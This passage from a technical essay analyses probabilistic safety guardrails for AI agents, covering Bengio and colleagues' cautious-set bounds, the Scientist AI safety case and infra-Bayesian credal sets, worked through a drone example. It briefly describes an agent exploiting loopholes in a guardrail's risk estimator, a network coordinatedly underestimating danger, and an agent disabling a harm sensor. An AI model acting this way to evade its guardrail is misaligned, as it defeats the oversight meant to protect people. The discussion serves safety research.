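The guardrail can now ignore theories with a very low posterior while keeping the true one. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and admits a theory to the *cautious set* if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. It rejects an action if any theory in the set gives a harm probability above the limit.

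The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is included in the set. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory therefore stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set, the highest harm probability under any theory in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability.

For the drone, the severe theory's posterior is 0.01 and the combined posterior of all three theories is 1, so the set includes the severe theory only if α is 0.01 or less. At α = 0.05 the set contains only the calm and moderate theories, and the highest harm probability is 0. At α = 0.004 the set also contains the severe theory, and the highest harm probability is 1. If the wind really is severe, with a prior of 0.1, and δ = 0.05, the theorem covers only values of α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. It therefore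 covers the guardrail with α = 0.004, which rejects the descent, but not the one with α = 0.05, which allows it. At α = 0.05 the bound, which is meant to be cautious, is lower than the posterior-weighted average of 0.01, because the average still gives the severe theory some weight.

The engineer doesn't know which theory is true, so must choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. If there are only three theories, α can be set to the smallest prior, but if there are infinitely many, the priors get arbitrarily close to zero and no single α works for all of them. The engineer then has to decide how improbable a theory the guardrail should protect against, which is similar to choosing D.

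For any α above zero, the set is finite and often manageable. If α = 0.004 and the leading theory has a posterior probability of 0.70, fewer than 90 theories can qualify, even if the prior includes millions.

An alternative bound, which doesn't need the set, is the largest product of a model's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true model's prior. For the drone this gives 0.01/0.005 = 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

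Taking the highest harm probability in a set also helps when the meaning of harm is in doubt. Suppose the harm data come from an impact sensor. One theory defines harm as the drone hitting something, and another as the sensor recording a hit. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so more data can't change the ratio of their posteriors. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If the first theory also counts disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then stop an agent from disabling it for the first time. After the sensor has failed, however, its records favour the wrong theory, perhaps strongly enough to remove the right one from the set.

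### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", like slot machine levers, and learns their payouts by trying them. In each episode, they gave each of ten arms a random list of ten zeros and ones that the agent could see. They also drew another such list and hid it from the agent. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both had a one, and each actual reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent had one theory for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all with the same prior.

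The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a threshold set at roughly the best arm's average reward. The arms with the highest expected rewards were therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent chose arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards, for up to 25 steps. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

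The team ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, using several limits on the probability of an explosion. The first guardrail used the largest product of posterior and harm, although its assumption of independent data was false here. The second used the cautious set, with several values of α. The third used the posterior average, and the fourth was a "cheating" guardrail that used the true explosion probabilities.

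With α close to zero, the cautious set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the limit hardly changed this, because the guardrail kept overestimating the danger. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few arms and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a limit of 10% the agent died so early that reward began to fall. The guardrail based on the largest product behaved much like one that used a cautious set with a low α.

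Even with the cheating guardrail, many deaths occurred at the 10% limit, because the limit applies to each action separately. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A reachability proof, by contrast, covers the whole flight.

Medium values of α did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. So the experiment doesn't show that the cautious set makes a better trade-off than simple averaging. The test also suited averaging, because the team drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which makes the average correct by construction across many episodes.

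Those medium values of α also came without a useful guarantee. The true theory had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so for δ = 0.05 the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing when α is above roughly 0.001. At the start of an episode, all the theories are equally probable and a guardrail with α = 0.05 admits only 20 of them, so the chance that the true theory is among them is about 2%.

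In a separate test without guardrails or explosions, the cautious set's estimate was at least as high as the true danger far more often than the theorem requires, but most of these cases involved fairly safe arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

### When none of the theories is true

All these results assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has a positive prior. If its prior is zero, δ times the prior is also zero, so no α is small enough.

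With independent data, the posterior then usually concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth in relative entropy. Those theories predict the observations best overall, but they may still be wrong about harm. Suppose the real downdraft is 1.5 m/s², and the engineer has only the calm, moderate and severe theories. The moderate theory is the closest, and after 500 of the noisy readings described above, its posterior will almost certainly be over 99.9%. Even a guardrail with α = 0.004 will then have dropped the severe theory. Under the moderate theory, the drone needs only 2.67 m to stop, so braking at 3 m is safe. It actually needs 3.2 m, and it hits the ground at 1 m/s. A guardrail with little data would have kept the severe theory and stopped the descent, so more evidence made the drone less safe here.

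Sometimes the posterior never converges. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the prior gives weight to only two theories: that it favours heads, and that it favours tails by the same amount. Each toss shifts the posterior towards one theory or the other, and it swings between near-certainty in each infinitely often. The drone's posterior would swing between moderate and severe in the same way if the real downdraft were exactly 2 m/s².

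An engineer can fix both drone examples by adding theories for the values in between. An assumption that all the theories share is harder to fix. If the downdraft is constant at all heights in every theory, a long series of readings at 10 m will make the posterior nearly certain of a value that may be too low near the ground. The filters that switched between constant bounds failed in the same way. A fixed bound of D = 3 would cover any wind that stays below 3 m/s², without describing how it varies. Realizability is a stronger requirement than containment, because a true theory has to give the right probabilities for everything the drone observes, including its sensor errors.

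Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a complete theory of the world is too large an object to work with. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as a person considering a risky step imagines a few stories about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for one model that gets everything right, but so far this is a proposal without a theorem. (Infra-Bayesian theorists, who reason with sets of distributions, have their own reply to the same problem.)

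A different reply comes from later work on *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, wants to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a safety case for Scientist AI's central component, a network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. They still require realizability, which they argue is plausible because their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Every known scientific model can be expressed this way and so would have a positive prior.

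The drawback is that individual theories get extremely small priors. Under the intended prior, each additional bit in a theory's description roughly halves its probability. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen typed characters, would start at around 10⁻³⁰. With that prior, the 2024 theorem would require an α below about 4 × 10⁻³² for δ = 0.05. Training data may raise the true theory's posterior enormously before deployment, and the engineer could then use that posterior as a new prior. But the engineer would need to know how high it was, even though nobody can identify the true theory.

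*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the Scientist AI proposal, includes a partial safeguard. If a situation has a probability of zero, the probability of harm in that situation is undefined, so the guardrail can refuse questions whose premise is nearly impossible. This would catch a drone's report of a downdraft far stronger than any theory allows, but probably not the downdraft of 1.5 m/s², because individual readings from that wind look ordinary under the moderate theory.

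### Obstacles to a working guardrail

Even with a true theory in the set, the guardrail may be too cautious to be useful. For example, under one theory the air is calm until the drone first goes below 4 m, and then a violent downdraft strikes. This theory fits every observation from above 4 m as well as the true one does. If it starts in the cautious set, it may well stay there, and the drone will never descend far enough to refute it. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. A human pilot who landed the drone a few times would refute the theory without the guardrail having to allow a risky descent.

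Computation is the next obstacle. A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but if the hidden lists had 40 digits instead of ten, there would be about a trillion theories. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate posteriors quickly, an approach called amortised inference. They expect the cautious set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior, and the guardrail must search that set for the most alarming theory each time the agent proposes an action.

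A network's estimates will contain errors. If engineers knew that an estimate was always within half a percentage point of the exact posterior probability, they could enforce a 2% limit by rejecting any action with an estimate of 1.5% or more, as with the margin for a learned value function. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend such margins. However, they assume that the network converges to the posterior as training continues, and leave it to future work to quantify the error that remains with a given amount of computing power. They also assume convergence only for typical questions, so the network may still be overconfident about rare ones.

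An agent that looks for actions the guardrail will approve may find exactly those rare questions. The 2024 paper raises the question of how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, and the 2026 paper excludes adversarial questions from its scope.

One way to check a network's probabilities is to test whether they are consistent with one another. The drone's overall crash probability must equal the average over the three theories, 0.01. If a network answers 0.001 when asked directly, its answer depends on how the question is phrased. Scientist AI's training is meant to penalise such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models, which get no such training, are consistent in this way, and notes that earlier studies found them breaking even simpler rules of probability. A network that passes this test can still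 give inaccurate probabilities.

The main theorem of the 2026 safety case bounds the probability that training produces a network that underestimates danger in a coordinated way, letting a harmful plan through. The bound is the largest share of such networks, at any given level of training error, among networks with random initial settings, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that this factor should be modest, because training does not reward a network for the consequences of its answers.

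To suggest how small the first quantity, the share of dangerous networks, might be, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must make 100 dangerous misjudgements with each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single misconception caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share would rise towards 1%. They also concede that neither quantity can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that the share is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

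This theorem measures danger by the posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern harm under the true theory. Its guardrail also returns to averaging over theories instead of taking the worst case over a cautious set. It blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. Suppose hovering has a crash probability of 0.0001 and descending has a crash probability of 0.01, the posterior average. Descending multiplies the odds of a crash by about 100, so a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would forbid it. If the battery is failing and hovering already has a crash probability of 0.009, descending raises the odds by only about 11%, and the same guardrail would allow it.

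Such a rule is sensitive to small risks when the alternative is very safe, but only if the posterior gives the relevant theory enough weight. When announcing the paper, LawZero claimed that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, without a trade-off. The paper is more careful, leaving open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards and assuming that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk within the designers' limit. Checking each answer separately does not establish this, because ten answers that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5 could together multiply them by almost 58.

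## The case for sets of probability distributions

An engineer who certifies the drone may know only that the terrain around a site cannot produce a downdraft above 3 m/s² and that a downdraft exceeds 1 m/s² in at most one descent in a hundred. A disturbance bound can express the first fact but not the second. A prior can express both, but it also requires a probability for every other range of downdrafts, and the engineer doesn't know those probabilities. A credal set can contain every distribution consistent with the two facts, so the engineer doesn't have to assume anything else.

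The philosopher Isaac Levi gave credal sets their name, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them, as Kosoy and Pathak recount in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Machine-learning researchers now use the same closed, convex sets to represent ambiguous beliefs, according to Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*

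The upper probability of an event, the highest that any member of the set gives it, has two counterparts. For a credal set C, an event A and a numerical payoff *f*, they are:

- lower probability of A = the minimum of P(A) over all P in C
- lower expectation of *f* = the minimum of E_P[*f*] over all P in C

(If no member attains the extreme value, mathematicians use the supremum or infimum, the value that members approach.) The upper probability of a drone crash and the lower probability of no crash add up to 1, so capping the upper probability of a crash at 1% is the same as requiring the lower probability of no crash to be at least 99%.

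### The drone with two facts about the wind

The drone descends at 4 m/s and brakes fully from a chosen height. The table shows which steady downdrafts would make it crash, and the upper probability of a crash given the two facts. The last column adds a third fact, that a downdraft exceeds 2 m/s² in at most one descent in a thousand.

| Braking height | Downdrafts that cause a crash | Upper probability, two facts | Upper probability, three facts |
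|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | above 0.8 m/s² | 1 | 1 |
| 2.67 m | above 1 m/s² | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 m | above 2 m/s² | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 6 m | above 2.67 m/s² | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 8 m | above 3 m/s² | 0 | 0 |

At 2.67 m, only a downdraft above 1 m/s² can cause a crash, so the chance of a crash is at most 1% under every distribution in the set. It is exactly 1% under one that assigns 99% probability to still air and 1% to a downdraft of 3 m/s². At 8 m, the drone survives every downdraft the engineer considers possible. At 2.5 m, a downdraft of 0.9 m/s² is enough to cause a crash, and the two facts allow such a downdraft on every descent.

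If the engineer knows only the first two facts, they can't show that braking at 6 m is better than braking at 2.67 m, because the rare strong downdrafts might all be close to 3 m/s². With a prior, the result would usually improve gradually between these heights, but only because of the engineer's guess about the shape of the distribution. The third fact gives the engineer evidence for part of that improvement.

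The 2.67 m is enough however the downdraft varies during a descent, as long as it never exceeds 1 m/s².

The lower expectation matters when the engineer has to weigh safety against another goal. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 points, a crash is worth 0, and braking at 8 m loses 3 points because the slow approach drains the battery. The lower expectation is 99 points for braking at 2.67 m and 97 for braking at 8 m, so an engineer who maximises it brakes at 2.67 m. With only the bound D = 3, the guaranteed values would be 0 and 97, and the engineer would brake at 8 m, because the bound leaves out the statistical knowledge that strong downdrafts are rare. If a crash counts as −1,000 points, though, the lower expectation at 2.67 m falls to 89, and braking at 8 m is better even with the credal set.

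### What a single prior hides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) collects the main arguments against insisting on one distribution. One is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be 0.5. An untossed coin that may be biased usually gets 0.5 as well, because nothing favours either side. A credal set can distinguish the two cases by giving exactly 0.5 for the tested coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

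Bayesians reply that the difference appears in how the probabilities respond to new evidence. One more toss hardly changes the estimate for the tested coin, but it can greatly change the estimate for the untested one. This is a good answer for someone who can keep tossing, but it doesn't help a guardrail that has to decide now. The guardrail treats two actions with the same average crash probability the same, whether that average comes from long records or from a guess.

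Engineers usually express ignorance with a single distribution by spreading the probability evenly, but the result depends on which quantity they spread it over. If every downdraft from 0 to 3 m/s² is equally likely, the drone needs more than 4 m to stop in one case out of three. If every stopping height from 2 to 8 m is equally likely, it needs more than 4 m in two cases out of three. Both assumptions describe the same ignorance, because the downdraft determines the stopping height. Using the set of all distributions on the range avoids the choice, but the upper probability that the drone needs more than 4 m is then 1.

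Using a single distribution also requires an assumption about how separate risks are related, whereas a worst-case proof does not. Suppose the drone's motors are weak on 2% of descents and the downdraft is strong on 1%, and the drone can cope with either problem but not both. The crash probability is 0.02% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 1% if cold weather causes both. A credal set can include distributions that cover the whole range of crash probabilities from 0 to 1%.

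The best-known example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single distribution makes both choices maximise expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Maximising the lower expectation explains both. The lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, while it is 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". But the choices don't prove that the rule is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists think people apply a habit suited to bets where the other side may have rigged the odds.

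Some statisticians, such as Martin (2026) in *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, make the stronger claim that anyone who wants to draw reliable, probability-like statements about unknowns from data has to use imprecise probabilities. Engineers can accept the more modest case that they sometimes know only some of the probabilities, and that a safety proof should be able to use the ones they know.

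### The other two positions as limiting cases

A credal set with one member is a single distribution, so its upper and lower probabilities are equal. To link credal sets to reachability, fix the drone's controller and starting state. Let a *disturbance history* be a record of the downdraft at every moment of the flight, and let F be the set of histories that lead to a crash. Take the credal set of all distributions over histories that stay within the bound D.

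The upper probability of F is always either 0 or 1. If no history within D leads to a crash, every distribution in the set gives F a probability of 0, so the upper probability is 0. If at least one history within D leads to a crash, the set includes the distribution that puts all its probability on that history, so the upper probability is 1.

An upper probability of 0 for unsafe outcomes under a controller is equivalent to a worst-case proof that the controller is safe. The safe set consists of the states from which some controller achieves an upper probability of 0. The choice of the worst distribution in the set of distributions replaces the imaginary opponent in the Hamilton–Jacobi game.

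A simple family of credal sets connects the two extremes. The engineer starts with a distribution P over histories within D and admits that, with probability ε, the history may come from any other distribution within D. If a crash is possible within D, its upper probability is

(1 − ε) · P(F) + ε.

At ε = 0 the upper probability is the Bayesian figure, and at ε = 1 it is the worst case. The descent with two wind theories had an average crash probability of 0.49%. With ε = 0.5% its upper crash probability is about 0.99%, which still meets the 1% limit. With ε = 1% it is about 1.49%, which exceeds the limit.

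### Hypotheses about part of the world

The Bayesian guarantees required a complete and true theory of what the drone observes. *Infra-Bayesianism* is an attempt to reason and learn without one. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy originated most of its ideas, and a collaborator writing as Diffractor set them out in 2020.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor starts by observing that an agent's environment contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents, so no theory the agent can compute will describe all of it exactly. But the agent may still be able to learn some property of its environment. In Diffractor's example, an agent that can't predict a sequence of bits might learn that every other bit is a zero. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property, which puts no constraint on the remaining bits.

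One such hypothesis for the drone is that the downdraft stays below 1 m/s² at heights above 4 m. It allows any wind pattern below 4 m and any behaviour by people on the landing site. Several such hypotheses can be true at once, because they constrain different things or the same thing more or less tightly.

The agent can still give prior weights to different hypotheses. It then takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these using the weights. Suppose one hypothesis about the site gives a crash an upper probability of 0.1% and another gives 2%, with weights of 70% and 30%. The combined upper probability is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%. An engineer who has no basis for choosing the weights can leave them out and use the worst case across hypotheses too, which gives 2%.

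### Why updating needs an offset

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and discard any member that gave the observation zero probability. An agent that does this and then maximises its lower expectation can abandon a plan that was best when it started.

In an example from Diffractor, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about two environments:

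- In COPY, the agent gets 1 point if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 points whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the remaining choice is what to say when it lands heads. Always saying "tails" has an expected value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an expected value of at least 0.5. Saying whatever the coin shows has expected values of 1 and 0.25, so it guarantees only 0.25. Before the toss, the better plan (without randomising) is therefore to say "tails" however the coin lands.

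If the coin lands heads, conditioning on the result rules out neither environment, because both gave it a probability of one half. Saying "heads" now earns 1 point in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Either answer guarantees only 0 points, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" earned 0.1 points in REVERSE HEADS, the agent would strictly prefer to say "heads", although the plan to say "tails" would still have been better before the toss.

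Conditioning goes wrong here because it discards the points the agent would have received in each environment if the coin had landed tails. The tails outcome contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. COPY is therefore less of a threat to the plan, but an agent that forgets these contributions treats the two environments as equally threatening.

Infra-Bayesians keep the missing amount by replacing each distribution with an *a-measure*, short for affine measure. It is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and *b* is an offset. Both numbers are at least zero. The a-measure gives a payoff *f* the value

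λ · E_μ[*f*] + *b*,

and the lower expectation is the infimum of these values over all a-measures in the set. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and *b* = 0.

Let L equal 1 on the histories that agree with the new observation and 0 on the rest, and let *g* be the payoff under the agent's plan. The update, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, is

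(λμ, *b*) → (λμL, *b* + λ · E_μ[(1 − L)*g*]).

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without scaling them back up to a total probability of 1. The second part adds the value of the excluded histories to the offset. When the coin lands heads, COPY keeps a weight of 0.5 and gets an offset of 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS keeps a weight of 0.5 and gets an offset of 0.25. The values are then:

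| Word | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values the agent calculated before the toss. Each a-measure still gives the value of the whole plan, including the part that can no longer happen, so the same a-measure gives the minimum and the agent keeps to its plan. A final step shifts and rescales the whole set, without changing the order of the values, so that constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1 respectively.

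The weights matter too. If one environment had given heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, conditioning on heads would have restored both to full weight. The a-measures keep the factors 0.9 and 0.1, so the environment that gave heads a low probability has less influence on what the agent does next.

Consistency makes the model harder to audit. The offset depends on the payoff and on what the agent planned to do in situations that never arose, so after an update the set no longer describes only the world. An auditor can't check it without also knowing the agent's goals and plans.

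### Learning which hypothesis is true

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends the bandit problem to credal sets. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and on every round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalises this to a wider class of problems, including some in which each round is an episode of many steps.

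They measure success by *regret*. Let V* be the highest lower expectation of any action under a true hypothesis. This is the highest expected reward the agent could guarantee per round if it knew that hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is T · V* minus the expected total reward. Because V* is a guaranteed value, the agent isn't penalised for failing to foresee the adversary's choices.

The assumptions are weaker than those of the Bayesian theorems, but they still limit where the results apply. At least one hypothesis in the agent's known class must be true, meaning that the distribution of outcomes lies within that hypothesis's set on every round, whatever has happened before. Within that set, the distribution can change over time and depend on the agent's past actions. The agent must also be able to calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household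 robot as an application. Fixed probabilities may describe the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour calls for a set of distributions and may depend on how the robot has treated them.

Their method turns prediction into a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far outside its set. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth never changes. Nobody can therefore profit reliably, so the predictions can't stay badly wrong for long.

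For linear problems, and for robust Markov decision processes with few states and actions, the resulting regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. If several hypotheses are true, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any of them guarantees. Including a vague but true hypothesis therefore doesn't weaken the long-run guarantee from a sharper true one in the class.

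These algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case in which the actions and outcomes each form a ball in Euclidean space, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome by linear equations. The constraints also must not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball. The algorithm's regret still grows roughly as √T, and its running time is polynomial in the problem size.

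Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, or if the actions form a general polytope. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

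A low-regret learner can still be dangerous. The efficient algorithm starts with a small estimate of what the adversary can do and enlarges it when average outcomes fall outside it. It chooses the action with the best worst case within that estimate, so it is pessimistic about the adversary's choices but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. A drone that learned this way would act as if downdrafts were weak until it encountered a strong one. The regret bound limits the total loss from such discoveries over many rounds, but it doesn't prevent a crash in the first strong downdraft. A safety guarantee requires starting with every hypothesis that might be true and removing only those that the evidence rules out.

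### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so the agent's actions never change the situation it faces next.

A set of a-measures is usually infinite, but its lower expectations depend only on its extreme points, much as how far a polygon extends in any direction depends only on its corners. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new extreme points. The program can therefore store a finite list of extreme points and update each one. At every step it calculates the lower expectation of each policy in a finite set, picks the policy with the highest value, acts, and updates. Given a single a-measure containing an ordinary prior, the program behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in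 four bandit problems.

In a test of Knightian uncertainty, an unknown mechanism sets new reward probabilities for two arms at every step. The first arm's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. At worst, when the first arm is at 0.7 and the second at 0.4, the agent's regret is 0.3 per step. An agent that always chose the first arm could have a regret of 0.5 per step.

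This is a modest advantage over Bayesian agents in general. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of a single corner of the allowed range, and the paper acknowledges that a uniform prior would also have led to the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't minimise regret. An agent that chose the second arm at random 62.5% of the time would have an average regret of at most about 0.19 per step, provided the mechanism couldn't foresee each random choice. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, since it keeps choosing the second arm however often the first gives a higher reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward.

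A second bandit experiment tested how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave points more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, and an ordinary prior over which arm gave points more often. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that chose the action with the highest expected reward.

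| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When danger was common, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and it avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the well-informed Bayesian. The worse arm yields 0.4 points less per pull on average, so that regret is equivalent to choosing it 99 times. Whether that regret is too high depends on how an operator weighs lost reward against the catastrophes that the Bayesian agent had in 1.5% of runs.

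The team also tried Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. The agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold, but it knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluates whole policies. Considering the worst case over a set of distributions seems to have contributed little, because nothing about the problem was ambiguous.

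All of this is very far from a world model of useful size. The program cannot handle even the drone, because braking changes the drone's height and speed, which determine what it can do next. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions, continuous states and large hypothesis spaces as future work.

### Whether the edges of a set need as much justification as a prior

The engineer still has to defend the figures 0.01 and 3, but this should be easier than defending a prior, because a partly specified hypothesis is a weaker claim. The credal set contains every prior that agrees with the two facts, so if one of those priors is correct, the true distribution lies in the set. The true distribution can also lie in the set when that prior is wrong. An auditor who accepts the prior therefore has to accept the set, but one who rejects the prior's shape between 1 and 3 m/s² may still accept the set.

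The reply works only if the set contains the prior that the engineer would otherwise have used. The set's sharp edges are also somewhat artificial, since the engineer probably can't say why the limit should be 0.01 and not 0.012. For the drone, setting the limit this much too low has a small effect. If strong downdrafts occur in 1.2% of descents, the crash probability when braking at 2.67 m is at most 1.2% instead of 1%. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that most people would already reject arbitrarily precise beliefs about many real-world questions, and that the real dispute is how imprecise beliefs should be in a given case. This weakens the objection in principle, but the engineer still has to decide where to set the limit.

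The edges of the set can also determine whether ordinary conditioning on data narrows its range of probabilities. Suppose the engineer considers every possible weighting of the calm and severe wind theories, from 0 to 100% on each. The morning's observations had a probability of 0.35 under the calm theory and 0.03 under the severe one. They strongly favour the calm theory, but the distribution that put 100% on the severe theory still does so after Bayes' rule, so the upper probability of severe wind stays at 1. No number of calm readings will lower it, as long as the severe theory doesn't make them impossible. If the engineer instead caps the initial weight on the severe theory at 50%, the same observations reduce its upper probability to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.35), or about 8%. The cap makes learning from the data possible, but choosing it is as much of a commitment as choosing a prior weight.

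### What happens when the set is too wide

An engineer who is unsure where to put the edges can widen the set. This makes containment more likely, but it may also raise the upper probability of harm, and it never lowers it. In the family with parameter ε, the upper probability of any harm that is possible within D is at least ε. If the limit on this upper probability is 1%, an engineer who sets ε above 1% will reject every action that could cause harm within D, however unlikely the harm is under P.

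Waiting is also an action, and if the set allows the battery to fail at any moment, hovering may have an upper crash probability of 1, just as landing does. The guardrail then rejects both, although the drone has to do one of them. Maximising the lower expectation doesn't help if the worst case is equally bad for every option.

With a wide enough credal set, an engineer who uses upper probabilities can't approve any action. Another rule, called maximality, has the opposite problem. It rules out an action only if some alternative has a higher expected value under *every* distribution in the set. As the set grows, fewer alternatives meet this condition, so the rule permits more actions, including reckless ones, until it forbids almost none.

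## Whether model errors persist, change or average out over time

So far, the downdraft in the drone example has mostly been steady. Real model errors can also change over time or cancel each other out. Much of the gap between worst-case and probabilistic guarantees comes from which of these behaviors the engineer assumes, and would remain even if everyone used probabilities.

### Ten steps without correction

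Suppose a vehicle should stay at position 0, but at each of ten steps a model error moves it by 1 in either direction, and nothing corrects its position.

An adversary who picks the direction of each one-unit error can move the vehicle from 0 to +10 in ten steps. If the direction is unknown but fixed, perhaps because the compass is mounted crooked, the vehicle always ends 10 units from 0, at either +10 or −10. If a fair coin decides the direction of each error independently, the vehicle reaches +10 only if all ten tosses pick the positive direction, with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Its typical distance from 0 (the root mean square) is then √10, or about 3.2 units.

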